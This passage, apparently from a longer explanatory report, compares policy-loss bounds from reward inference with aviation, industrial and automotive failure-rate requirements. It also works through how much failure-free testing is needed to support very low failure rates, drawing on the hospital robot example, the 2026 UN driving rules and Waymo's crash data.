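Ten units of care imply that a slip is between 1,024 and 2,048 times as bad as one unit of effort. The action itself ("carry the patient along this path") would have been the same if this ratio, L, were much smaller.

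In a hospital, a robot would have to infer how careful a nurse is being from signs such as speed, posture and grip, and it would need to know how much time and effort extra care takes. These signs can mislead, because some people are cautious about everything and nobody takes special care around a hazard they haven't noticed. Even if the robot estimated severity accurately, the bound would still apply only to an average. Policies A and B have equal losses even when the robot knows that a drop is worth −90.

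Mistakes are another possible source of information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) infers rewards by watching an agent that is still learning. It argues that expert demonstrations alone cannot show an intention to avoid dangerous situations. A learner that gets into danger and then changes its behavior provides some of the missing evidence. Hospitals would need to collect such evidence with mannequins rather than patients.

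Reducing the bound can make a policy more cautious when severity is uncertain, as Brown and Niekum showed in an experiment. They gave an agent one demonstration in a small grid of white and red cells. The demonstration showed that red was worse than white, but not by how much. The most likely reward function made red only slightly worse, and a policy based on it was less cautious about crossing red cells. They then changed the policy one state at a time, choosing whichever change most reduced the 0.99 quantile of the loss. The final policy avoided the red cells.

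This behaviour is sensible, and a method that uses only a single inferred reward can't produce it. The behaviour occurs because the posterior still gives enough probability to rewards in which red is very bad. The normalised prior makes that easy with two features, but harder as the number of features grows.

### The best achievable policy may also fail

Policy loss measures the distance from the best that the robot could do. Suppose that the robot's hands are weak and the beds are high, so that even its best lifting policy drops one patient in 200. With the original rewards of 10 and −90, that policy's expected return is

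$$0.995 \times 10 + 0.005 \times (-90) = 9.5$$

If no other policy has a higher average return, the lifting policy's loss is zero. The robot could instead decline every lift and call a nurse. That policy never drops anyone, but its return is 0 and its loss is 9.5. A hospital that accepted only policies with a loss below 1 would therefore accept the first policy, which drops about 36 people a year, and reject the second.

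This conclusion can reverse if a drop is more severe. If a drop were worth less than −1,990, calling a nurse would become the best policy and the lifting policy would have a positive loss. The comparison with the best policy is therefore least reliable when the algorithm has underestimated the severity, which is the likely error under a normalised prior.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) criticise comparisons with the optimum for a related reason. Performance can fall short of the best and still be beneficial, so a result about that shortfall can't separate helpful from harmful outcomes. They propose comparing performance with the *baseline value* instead, which is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. In the hospital, this is the expected return if nurses keep using their present equipment. If they drop one patient in 50,000,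 a robot that drops one in 200 makes things worse, even if it is the best possible robot.

A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, so falling below it isn't enough for a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a second reference, the *orthogonal value*, which is the expected return of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. They measure the degree of catastrophe by how far performance has dropped from the baseline towards this value. They are concerned with AI that undoes the benefits of past human activity, and the definition suits outcomes on that scale. But it wouldn't distinguish policies A and B, because it also measures performance by expected return.

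### The driving test

Brown and Niekum also tested their bound in a driving simulator, which is closer to a practical safety problem than a grid. The agent's car travels faster than the surrounding traffic on a three-lane highway and has to change lanes to avoid hitting other cars. It can also leave the road on either side. Brown and Niekum recorded one demonstration of 100 steps, in which the driver changed lanes at random but had no collisions and never left the road. They then used the bound to rank three policies:

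| Policy | Behaviour | Average collisions | Bound from the posterior | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-safe | Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| On-road | Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Nasty | Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The figures are averages over 20 repetitions. The posterior bound ranked the policies correctly after a single demonstration, while the worst-case bound ranked the only safe policy last. Collisions occupy fewer steps than lane positions do, so a difference in lane use affected the worst-case bound more than a difference in crashes. The posterior accounts for what the driver was trying to do, which was enough in this test to identify the safest policy.

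The size of the bound is much less informative. The reward uses six features, five for the lanes and off-road areas and one for a collision. Since the absolute weights add up to 1, one step in collision can lower the return by at most 1, and the discount factor of 0.9 reduces the effect of later collisions. A policy that drives as well as possible, except that it hits a car in the third step of every episode, would lose at most $0.9^2 = 0.81$ from that collision. Its loss would be within the bound of 0.85 even though its catastrophe probability is 100%.

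Another policy could drive perfectly for 24 steps and then be in collision at every step from then on. Its loss would be at most

$$\frac{0.9^{24}}{1 - 0.9} \approx 0.80$$

which is also below 0.85. Neither calculation requires an error in the posterior. They hold under the harshest penalty for collisions that the normalisation allows.

Right-safe had no collisions, so its bound of 0.85 must largely reflect uncertainty about lanes. It prefers the right lane, while the demonstrator used all three, and under some plausible rewards that preference substantially lowers its return. On-road averaged 13.65 collisions, but its bound was only 28% higher, at 1.09. A reader who saw only the two bounds could not tell which car ignored the traffic.

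The reward also leaves out a hazard in the simulator, tailgating. The agent can observe whether it is tailgating, which is one of its 12 state features but not one of the six reward features. A policy could therefore follow other cars dangerously closely without any direct penalty under any sampled reward.

The method ranked existing policies well in this experiment. The experiment did not check the size of the bound, because Brown and Niekum deliberately avoided inventing a "true" reward to compare it with. Deciding whether to put one of those cars on a road would require a different number, the probability of a severe failure in a single episode.

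### Can a small enough loss limit the probability?

A supporter of expected return could object that policies A and B are equally good. If a drop lowers the return by 100 and a slow lift lowers it by 0.1, then one drop per thousand lifts lowers the total by exactly as much as making all thousand lifts slightly slower. On this view, anyone who finds that exchange outrageous should give the drop a larger penalty, because a large enough penalty makes even rare failures strongly affect the average. Uesato and colleagues do this in an example about a self-driving car company, which decides that one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Any policy that crashes more often than once in 100 million miles then has a negative expected return.

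This reply leads to a real bound on catastrophe probability. Suppose that a catastrophic episode always earns at least C less than the best expected return V*, and that no episode earns more than V*. If catastrophes happen with probability p, the policy's expected return is at most V* − pC. Its loss is therefore at least pC, and

$$p \le \frac{\text{policy loss}}{C}$$

For policy B this gives 0.1/100 = 0.001, which equals its drop rate. So the hospital can get the guarantee it wants by requiring a very small loss bound. To limit drops to one in a million with a severity of 100, it needs a bound of 0.0001.

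Policy A would fail that test by a factor of a thousand, although it never drops anyone. The test is so strict that it rules out almost any slowness or discomfort as well as falls. In the grid-world comparison, where a single step could reduce the return by at most 1, the average 0.95-quantile bound after nine perfect demonstrations was 0.13. If a catastrophe consisted of one step with that maximum loss, the bound would limit its probability to 13% at best, before discounting.

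The bound also requires that no episode's return exceed V*. A careful policy might always earn 10, while a faster one earns 12 in 98% of lifts and −90 in the other 2%, for an expected return of 9.96. If the careful policy is the best available, the fast one has a loss of only 0.04. Dividing by 100, the difference between the careful policy's return and the return from a fall, would give a bound of one dropped patient in 2,500. The fast policy actually drops one in 50, because the extra return from its successful lifts offsets nearly all of the loss from the falls.

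A more general version of the formula allows for this. Let $G_{\max}$ be the most that any episode can earn, and let C now be the gap between that maximum and the best catastrophic episode. Then

$$p \le \frac{(G_{\max} - V^*) + \text{policy loss}}{C}$$

For the fast policy, the right-hand side is (2 + 0.04)/102 = 0.02, which is the true drop rate. For the weak-handed robot whose best policy drops one patient in 200, it is (0.5 + 0)/100 = 0.005, also the true rate. Reducing the loss to zero leaves the first term in place, so further learning can't bring this limit below a minimum set by the task and the reward.

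We still need to know C if we divide the loss by some other scale. Trinh and colleagues divide it by the gap between the best policy and a random one, and one of their thresholds was 0.3. In the hospital example, that gap would be 100 if a random policy dropped every patient. A robot could then drop 30% of its patients, perform perfectly otherwise, and be exactly at the threshold. If random actions usually left the patient safely in bed, the same threshold would correspond to a different drop rate.

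Brown and Niekum mention that their framework can accommodate other measures, which could replace either the quantile or the policy loss. They suggest replacing value at risk with CVaR, which accounts better for unlikely reward functions, but each loss would still be based on expected return. They would also allow the policy loss to be any function of a reward and a policy, so someone could replace it with a measure of bad episodes, such as the average of the worst 1% of returns or the probability that an episode's return falls below a threshold. This would address the averaging directly. The severity problem would remain, because if the inferred reward penalizes falls too lightly, an episode in which a patient is dropped might still have a return above the threshold.

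If the hospital can say which states are catastrophic, it can replace expected return with the probability of catastrophe. That probability would be the same for every sampled reward, so the posterior over rewards would be unnecessary. Brown and Niekum's method already assumes that the robot can work out where a policy leads, so the algorithm could compute this probability before multiplying by any reward weights.

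Without a reliable model, the hospital could estimate the same probability from experiments. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid for 300,000 episodes, after which it fell about once in every 110,000 episodes. To estimate that rate, they needed a definition of falling and a great many episodes, but they didn't need to judge how bad a fall is compared with other outcomes.

Hospital staff can easily define a fall, but they may not think to list a twisted shoulder or a dislodged breathing tube, even though an experienced nurse prevents both in every lift. When nobody can list every failure in advance, the robot has to learn what counts as one, and the demonstrations are the obvious source.

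## How does safety engineering state its requirements?

Safety engineers start with a list of failures. In civil aviation, they go through each function of an aircraft, work out what would happen if it stopped or malfunctioned, and grade the result by severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator on its safety rule for large aircraft, calls this a functional hazard assessment. The FAA accepts that a complete list depends on experienced judgement, so aviation also has no automatic way to catch an omission like the hospital's dislodged breathing tube. But every serious failure on the list gets its own requirement that good performance elsewhere can't satisfy.

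Requirements take two forms, and large aircraft have to meet both. A *failure rate* limits how often a defined failure may happen, for example per hour or per mile. A *hard constraint* rules something out altogether, such as a machine state, an action or a type of design.

### Severity sets the permitted rate

The FAA's scale has four grades of failure that affect safety:

| Severity | Effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour (approximate) |
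|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | More than one death, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

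The rate is the number of times engineers predict the failure will occur over the working lives of all aircraft of that type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The binding rule gives no number. It requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects one to happen to any aircraft of the type before they have all retired. The numbers come from the guidance, under which a calculated rate of three in a billion can still count as "on the order of" one in a billion.

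The permitted rate depends only on what the failure does to the aircraft and to people. An aircraft that saves fuel or has a quieter cabin gets no extra allowance for crashes. Expected return does let benefits offset failures, which is how the invented fast lifting policy could drop one patient in 50 and still have a loss of only 0.04. Under a failure-rate requirement, the hospital would count the drops, compare their rate with the limit and reject the policy. Regulators may weigh costs and benefits when they choose a limit, but a manufacturer can't use its own product's benefits to justify exceeding it.

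The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking that total directly meant analysing every hazard together, which was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, one per billion flight hours.

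The limit therefore applies to each type of failure, not to crashes overall. The FAA has aligned its categories with those in the European regulator's guidance. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator also plans to apply the one-in-a-billion figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

### Rates in factories and cars

Factories and chemical plants use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It applies to *safety functions*, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. The more a plant relies on a function to reduce risk, the higher the *safety integrity level* (SIL) it needs:

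| Level | Chance of failing when needed (used once a year or less) | Dangerous failures per hour (used more often or continuously) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

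The standard needs two units because some safety functions spend most of their lives waiting. Suppose that the lifting robot has an emergency brake that locks its arms if the power fails. A fault in the brake does no harm until then, but nobody will notice it either, unless someone tests the brake. If dangerous faults arise at a rate λ per hour and staff test the brake every T hours, a fault will have been present for half that interval on average. The chance that the brake fails when needed is therefore about

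$$\lambda \cdot \frac{T}{2}$$

With one fault per million hours and a yearly test, the brake's average probability of failing when needed is 0.000001 × 4,380, or one in 228, which is in the SIL 2 range. Monthly tests reduce it to about one in 2,700, in the SIL 3 range, although the brake's fault rate is unchanged.

Adding a second brake helps less than one might expect. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), a set of training slides, gives a formula for two redundant channels. If we leave out repair times and faults that the system detects by itself, it becomes

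$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2\lambda^2T^2}{3} + \beta\lambda\frac{T}{2}$$

where β is the share of faults that disable both brakes at once, perhaps because the same technician adjusted both incorrectly. If β is zero, yearly tests give a failure chance of one in 39,000. If β is 5%, the chance is one in 4,100, and nearly all of it comes from the shared faults.

Carmakers have a similar standard, ISO 26262, which grades hazards from A to D according to how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent an accident. For random hardware failures, the target is less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours at level D and less than one per 10 million hours at levels B and C.

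### From an hourly rate to a lift and a fleet

A hospital thinks in lifts and years, so it has to convert hourly rates. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one in t hours is

$$p = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

which is very close to λt when that product is small. Suppose that the requirement is no more than one dropped patient per million hours of lifting, and that a lift takes three minutes, or 0.05 hours. The chance of a drop in one lift may then be at most one in 20 million.

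A robot that performs 20 lifts a day spends 365 hours a year lifting. A fleet of 1,000 robots spends 365,000 hours. The same formula gives the chance that at least one patient in the whole fleet is dropped during the year:

| Drops per hour of lifting | Chance per lift | Expected drops a year, 1,000 robots | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 20 billion | 0.0004 | 0.04% |
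| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20 million | 0.37 | 31% |
| 0.02 (policy B) | 1 in 1,000 | 7,300 | Almost 100% |

Policy B is the invented policy that had a loss of only 0.1. It drops patients 20,000 times as often as the requirement allows.

The rate also depends on which hours are counted. If the manufacturer counted every hour that a robot was switched on, policy B's rate would fall from 0.02 per hour to about 0.0008, even though just as many patients would end up on the floor. The FAA prevents a similar problem with failures that can occur only in one phase of a flight, such as landing. The manufacturer has to meet the limit per flight and can't average the risk over the hours of cruise. Otherwise, an aircraft that made ten-hour flights would be allowed ten times as many landing failures per flight as one that made one-hour flights.

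### Hard constraints

Aviation's best-known hard constraint is that no single failure may be catastrophic. Designers have to assume that any one part will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and make sure the aircraft survives. A valve that failed once in 10 billion hours would easily meet the numerical limit, but if the aircraft couldn't land safely without it, the design would still break the rule.

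The FAA treats several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The two brakes that share 5% of their faults would fail this test until someone removed the shared causes. The FAA makes an exception for failures so implausible that any experienced person would conclude they wouldn't happen, but it forbids using probability calculations to justify that exception.

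Hidden faults get extra attention because they can leave a design without its backup. One way to satisfy the FAA is to multiply the hidden part's failure rate by the time it can go unchecked and keep the product below one in 1,000. For the robot's brake, this product would be about nine in 1,000 with yearly tests, which is too high, and 0.7 in 1,000 with monthly tests.

Designers add these rules because the analysis behind a calculated failure rate is uncertain. For the same reason, the FAA generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a failure is extremely improbable. If an engineer overestimates a part's reliability by a factor of 1,000, the calculated failure rate will be far too low, but an aircraft designed to tolerate the loss of that part can still land.

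An *interlock* builds a hard constraint into a machine by blocking an action until some condition holds. For example, a switch on a factory guard door can keep a press from running while the door is open. The lifting robot could have an interlock that keeps its arms closed until sensors in the wheelchair detect the patient's weight. The arms would stay closed even if the learned policy signaled them to open too early, so the hospital wouldn't need to trust the policy on that point. But the interlock can also fail, so its own failure rate needs to be specified. It also protects only against the hazard its designer had in mind, and a heavy bag on the seat might cause it to unlock the arms.

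The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, incorporated earlier guidance on two kinds of limit for robots that share a workspace with people. With *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot has to stop before a person can reach it. If someone approaches at 1.6 metres a second and the robot needs 0.4 seconds to react and stop, the person covers 0.64 metres in that time. If the robot also moves 0.2 metres towards the person while braking, the two must start at least 0.84 metres apart, plus an allowance for sensor error. *Power and force limiting* permits contact but caps the force and pressure on each part of the body.

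Neither limit would be enough for the lifting robot. It can't keep its distance from a patient it is carrying, and a cap on force prevents crushing but not dropping. Its designers would need other constraints, such as a minimum number of secure contact points before the patient leaves the bed.

### Faults that do not occur at random

Failure rates suit parts that wear out or break, but not design mistakes. If a program has a bug, every copy has it from the first day, and it will cause trouble whenever the situation that triggers it arises. A backup computer running the same program won't help. The FAA therefore distinguishes *failures*, in which something stops working as intended, from *errors*, such as a mistake in the requirements or the design. Errors can cause failures, but data on how often components break will not predict them.

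Engineers can test simple systems exhaustively, but complex ones have too many possible states. For complex systems, the FAA accepts *development assurance*, which means planned and systematic work to find and correct errors. Developers write down what the system must do, check that those requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. This work has to be more rigorous when the possible consequences are worse.

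Industrial standards also combine failure rates with rules about design and process. The *SIL Methodology Brochure* from the equipment manufacturer ABB lists three things that determine whether a safety function reaches its integrity level: its tolerance of hardware faults, its failure rate or chance of failing on demand, and the methods used to design it. A function with a very low calculated failure rate can still miss its level if it falls short on either of the other two.

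A learned policy can cause harm without a broken part or a conventional bug. Suppose the lifting robot was trained only on demonstrations with patients who could hold on to it, and it drops one who can't. Its motors, sensors and software may all have worked as designed. ISO 21448, another standard for road vehicles, covers hazards of this kind, which arise when the intended function isn't good enough for the situation or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Under the standard, developers sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then redesign the system to address the known hazards and search for unknown ones.

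UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires developers to make a structured argument, supported by evidence, that their product is acceptably safe in a particular setting. This argument is called a *safety case*. The standard doesn't prescribe one failure rate or road test for every product. Developers choose their claims, defend them to an assessor, and keep monitoring the product for signs that an assumption was wrong.

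### Automated driving in 2026

The same approach underlies the first global rules for fully automated driving, which a UN vehicle standards forum adopted on 24 June 2026. One version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle. The other, a global technical regulation, takes effect through each country's own rule-making, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the package was expected to enter into force about a month after adoption.

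The draft global regulation requires an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This overall performance standard sets no maximum number of deaths or crashes per hour. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail criteria than on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

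Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system and show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must also record safety data and keep reporting on performance after the vehicles go on sale. The rules are technology-neutral (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*), so a learned driving policy has to meet the same standard as hand-written software.

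In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard of a competent and careful driver. Under the proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer could compare its system with a model of a reference driver or define the behaviour expected of a good driver. Two companies could therefore meet the same rule by different measures. The forum's working group planned to consider a fuller version of the guidance in September.

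China's delegate told the working group in January that China's regulation builds on the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the UN rules but describes them as the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

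### A requirement beside a policy-loss certificate

A sample requirement for the lifting robot might read:

*The robot shall drop no more than one patient per million hours of lifting, and no single failure shall cause a drop.*

The certificate from Brown and Niekum's method reads quite differently. It limits the policy loss to b for at least 95% of the posterior probability over rewards. It lacks three things that the requirement has:

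| | Sample requirement | Policy-loss certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Named hazard | A dropped patient | None, because one total combines falls, comfort and speed |
| Unit of exposure | An hour of lifting | None for failures, because the 95% refers to reward functions |
| Absolute limit | One drop per million hours | None, because b is a distance from the best achievable average |

The hospital can calculate from the first requirement that 1,000 robots have a 31% chance of at least one drop a year, and decide whether to accept that risk. It cannot calculate this chance from a loss of 0.1, because policies A and B both have that loss but very different drop rates.

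An absolute limit also applies when every available policy is dangerous. The best policy for the invented robot with weak hands had a loss of zero, but under the sample requirement, the hospital still couldn't use the robot until someone improved its hands.

The UN's driving standard is also relative, but it compares the machine with a good human driver rather than with the best the machine could do. This is closer to the baseline value of Marklund and colleagues, which is based on what would happen without the machine.

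A robot that refused every lift would satisfy the sample requirement, so the hospital also needs to know whether the robot is useful. A policy-loss bound can help show this. In a safety case, the bound could support a claim that the robot balances comfort and speed much as a nurse would want, but the claim that it rarely drops anyone would need different evidence.

### Criticisms of numerical targets

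The FAA acknowledges that data on component failures are usually too imprecise to give accurate probabilities. It asks manufacturers to justify their assumptions and to build in extra caution where they can't validate the data. This makes an underestimate less likely, but it can't correct for a hazard that nobody has thought of.

The limit of one in a billion is also based on a round guess that an aircraft has 100 ways to fail catastrophically. An aircraft with 500, each exactly at the limit, would have five times the intended total. The FAA replies that the values have stayed the same since Concorde because aircraft designed under them have proved acceptably safe in service. That record is good evidence for the whole approach, including the single-failure rule and engineering judgement, but weaker evidence for the number alone. The FAA warns against using the numbers without the rest of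 the guidance. A calculated rate below one in a billion isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

A manufacturer can also calculate a failure's probability correctly but apply the wrong limit because it misclassified the failure. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would quickly counteract it. The lower category had a looser probability limit and allowed a single failure to cause the activation. In 2020, Congress told the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times, and the 2024 guidance implements this.

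Some risks are hard to express as a probability. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate how often flight crews will make mistakes. It also exempts some evacuation equipment from numerical analysis because evacuations vary too much. Instead, it requires particular design features or reliability tests. Hospitals may face the same difficulty with patients who panic or grab at the robot.

Critics of expected return might add that a failure rate is also an average. Suppose the robot drops only very heavy patients, who account for 1% of lifts, and drops them once in every 200,000 attempts. The average is one drop in 20 million lifts, which meets the sample requirement, but the risk to heavy patients is 100 times the average. Under the FAA's guidance, when an aircraft is designed to handle a particular condition, such as landing in very poor visibility, engineers should usually assume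 in the calculation that the condition is present. A hospital could address the problem in the same way by requiring the robot to meet the limit for heavy patients alone.

The lowest limits are also hard to prove. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm the rate for a new aircraft by flying it. Engineers instead calculate it from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and sensors and from the way the design combines them. A learned policy isn't built from parts with known failure rates, so its developers need another kind of evidence.

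## How much evidence does a very low failure rate require?

The hospital can get the most direct evidence by running the robot many times under realistic conditions, preferably with mannequins, and counting how often it drops one. If drops are rare, the count will usually be zero, so the hospital needs to know how much a series of trials without a drop proves about the failure rate.

### The zero-failure rule

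Suppose that a policy drops the patient with probability p in each lift, and that one lift has no effect on the next. The chance that n lifts in a row all go well is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the drop rate is below p, the hospital needs a clean run so long that a robot with a drop rate of p would have had at most a 5% chance of completing it:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

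The approximation works because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small.

| Claimed limit on drops | Failure-free lifts needed | One robot, 20 lifts a day | 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 lifts | 2,995 | 5 months | Less than a day |
| 1 in 1 million lifts | 3 million | 410 years | 5 months |
| 1 in 20 million lifts (the sample requirement) | 60 million | 8,200 years | 8 years |

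For aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours, the same arithmetic gives about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years of continuous operation by one machine.

Shorter tests are weak evidence of a low failure rate. For example, a robot that drops one patient in a thousand has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 lifts without a drop. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6.

The 95% means that the test would pass a dangerous robot, one with a drop rate of p, at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this particular robot is safe, which also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe before the test.

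The lifts also have to be independent and representative. Lifting the same mannequin from the same bed 3,000 times mostly repeats one lift. The test has to include the mix of patients, beds and staff that the robot will work with in service, and someone has to notice every failure.

### When a failure occurs or something changes

One drop doesn't make the claim impossible, but it does make the test longer. If k drops occur in n lifts, the hospital needs

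$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} \le 0.05$$

With no drops, this reduces to the zero-failure rule. The required n is about 4.7/p with one drop, 6.3/p with two, and 7.8/p with three. A robot that has dropped one mannequin needs about 4.7 million lifts in total to support a limit of one in a million.

The hospital should choose the test's length in advance. If it plans 3 million lifts and extends the test to 4.7 million only when it sees a drop, a robot with a drop rate of exactly one in a million gets two chances to pass. Its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

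These figures assume that nobody repairs the robot after the drop, but engineers would want to. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much worse the new fault could be. The only way they see to become confident in the repair is to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

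Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In another set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

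Old evidence is also weaker when the environment changes. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another. A clean record on a rehabilitation ward may count for little in intensive care. Retraining a learned policy can also change its behaviour in situations that the new training data did not cover, so the hospital would need a specific reason to carry over the old count.

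### Two arguments from 1993

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined how engineers might avoid such long tests. Their example is a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or one in 10 billion per hour. A tester with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

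One possible shortcut was to extrapolate from the rate at which debugging improves a program. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to six experimental programs and assumed it would continue to the target. In one program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. That program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

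Another shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But this benefit depends on independence, which testing can't establish either. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, joint failures would occur less than once in a billion hours, but the true rate might be once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures in either case.

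Experiments had already given reasons to doubt that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independent failures would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

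Littlewood and Strigini also approached the problem with Bayesian statistics. They consider an observer with no initial opinion about a program's failure rate, who then watches it run for $t_0$ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

This probability is one half when t equals $t_0$, so after 1,000 good hours, the observer has an even chance of seeing 1,000 more. To have an even chance of seeing a billion more, the observer must already have seen a billion.

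Both papers claim that nobody could know a program was extremely reliable until it had been in service for a very long time. They don't conclude that such software can't exist. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on software that reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, under which an assessor could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

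However, Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli themselves note that if a program receives one input a month and a tester can try an input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. A lifting policy takes thirty actions a second, and each depends on what happened before, so a tester can't speed up testing this way without a simulator.

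### What driverless cars have shown

Self-driving cars are the largest public test of a failure-rate claim for machines with learned components. Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to them in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

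Waymo, the robotaxi company that succeeded that Google project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example, but Waymo's record includes at least one death. A crash report to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2025), lists a fatality in a collision between a driverless Waymo and a motorcycle in Tempe, Arizona. According to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), the motorcyclist ran into the back of the empty car and was then struck by another driver, who fled.

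Even if that were the only fatal crash in those miles, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be 4.7 divided by 271.3 million, or about 1.7 per 100 million miles. That is above the national figure of 1.09, which is only a rough comparison because it covers every kind of road and vehicle. Waymo also considers its mileage too small for a statistical comparison of deaths and doesn't publish one.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. It had three of these more serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate of such crashes is therefore 2.9 per 100 million miles, less than a seventh of the human rate of 21.

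Researchers at IIHS, an American road safety institute, also found fewer injury crashes in their independent analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The reduction was 81% over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers couldn't calculate rates for other robotaxi companies, which don't have to publish their mileage.

These rates count involvement in a crash, whoever caused it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. To measure the rate of crashes caused by the software, a developer would need to define fault and count those crashes separately. The record also comes from five urban areas with no appreciable snowfall, and the comparison leaves out freeways.

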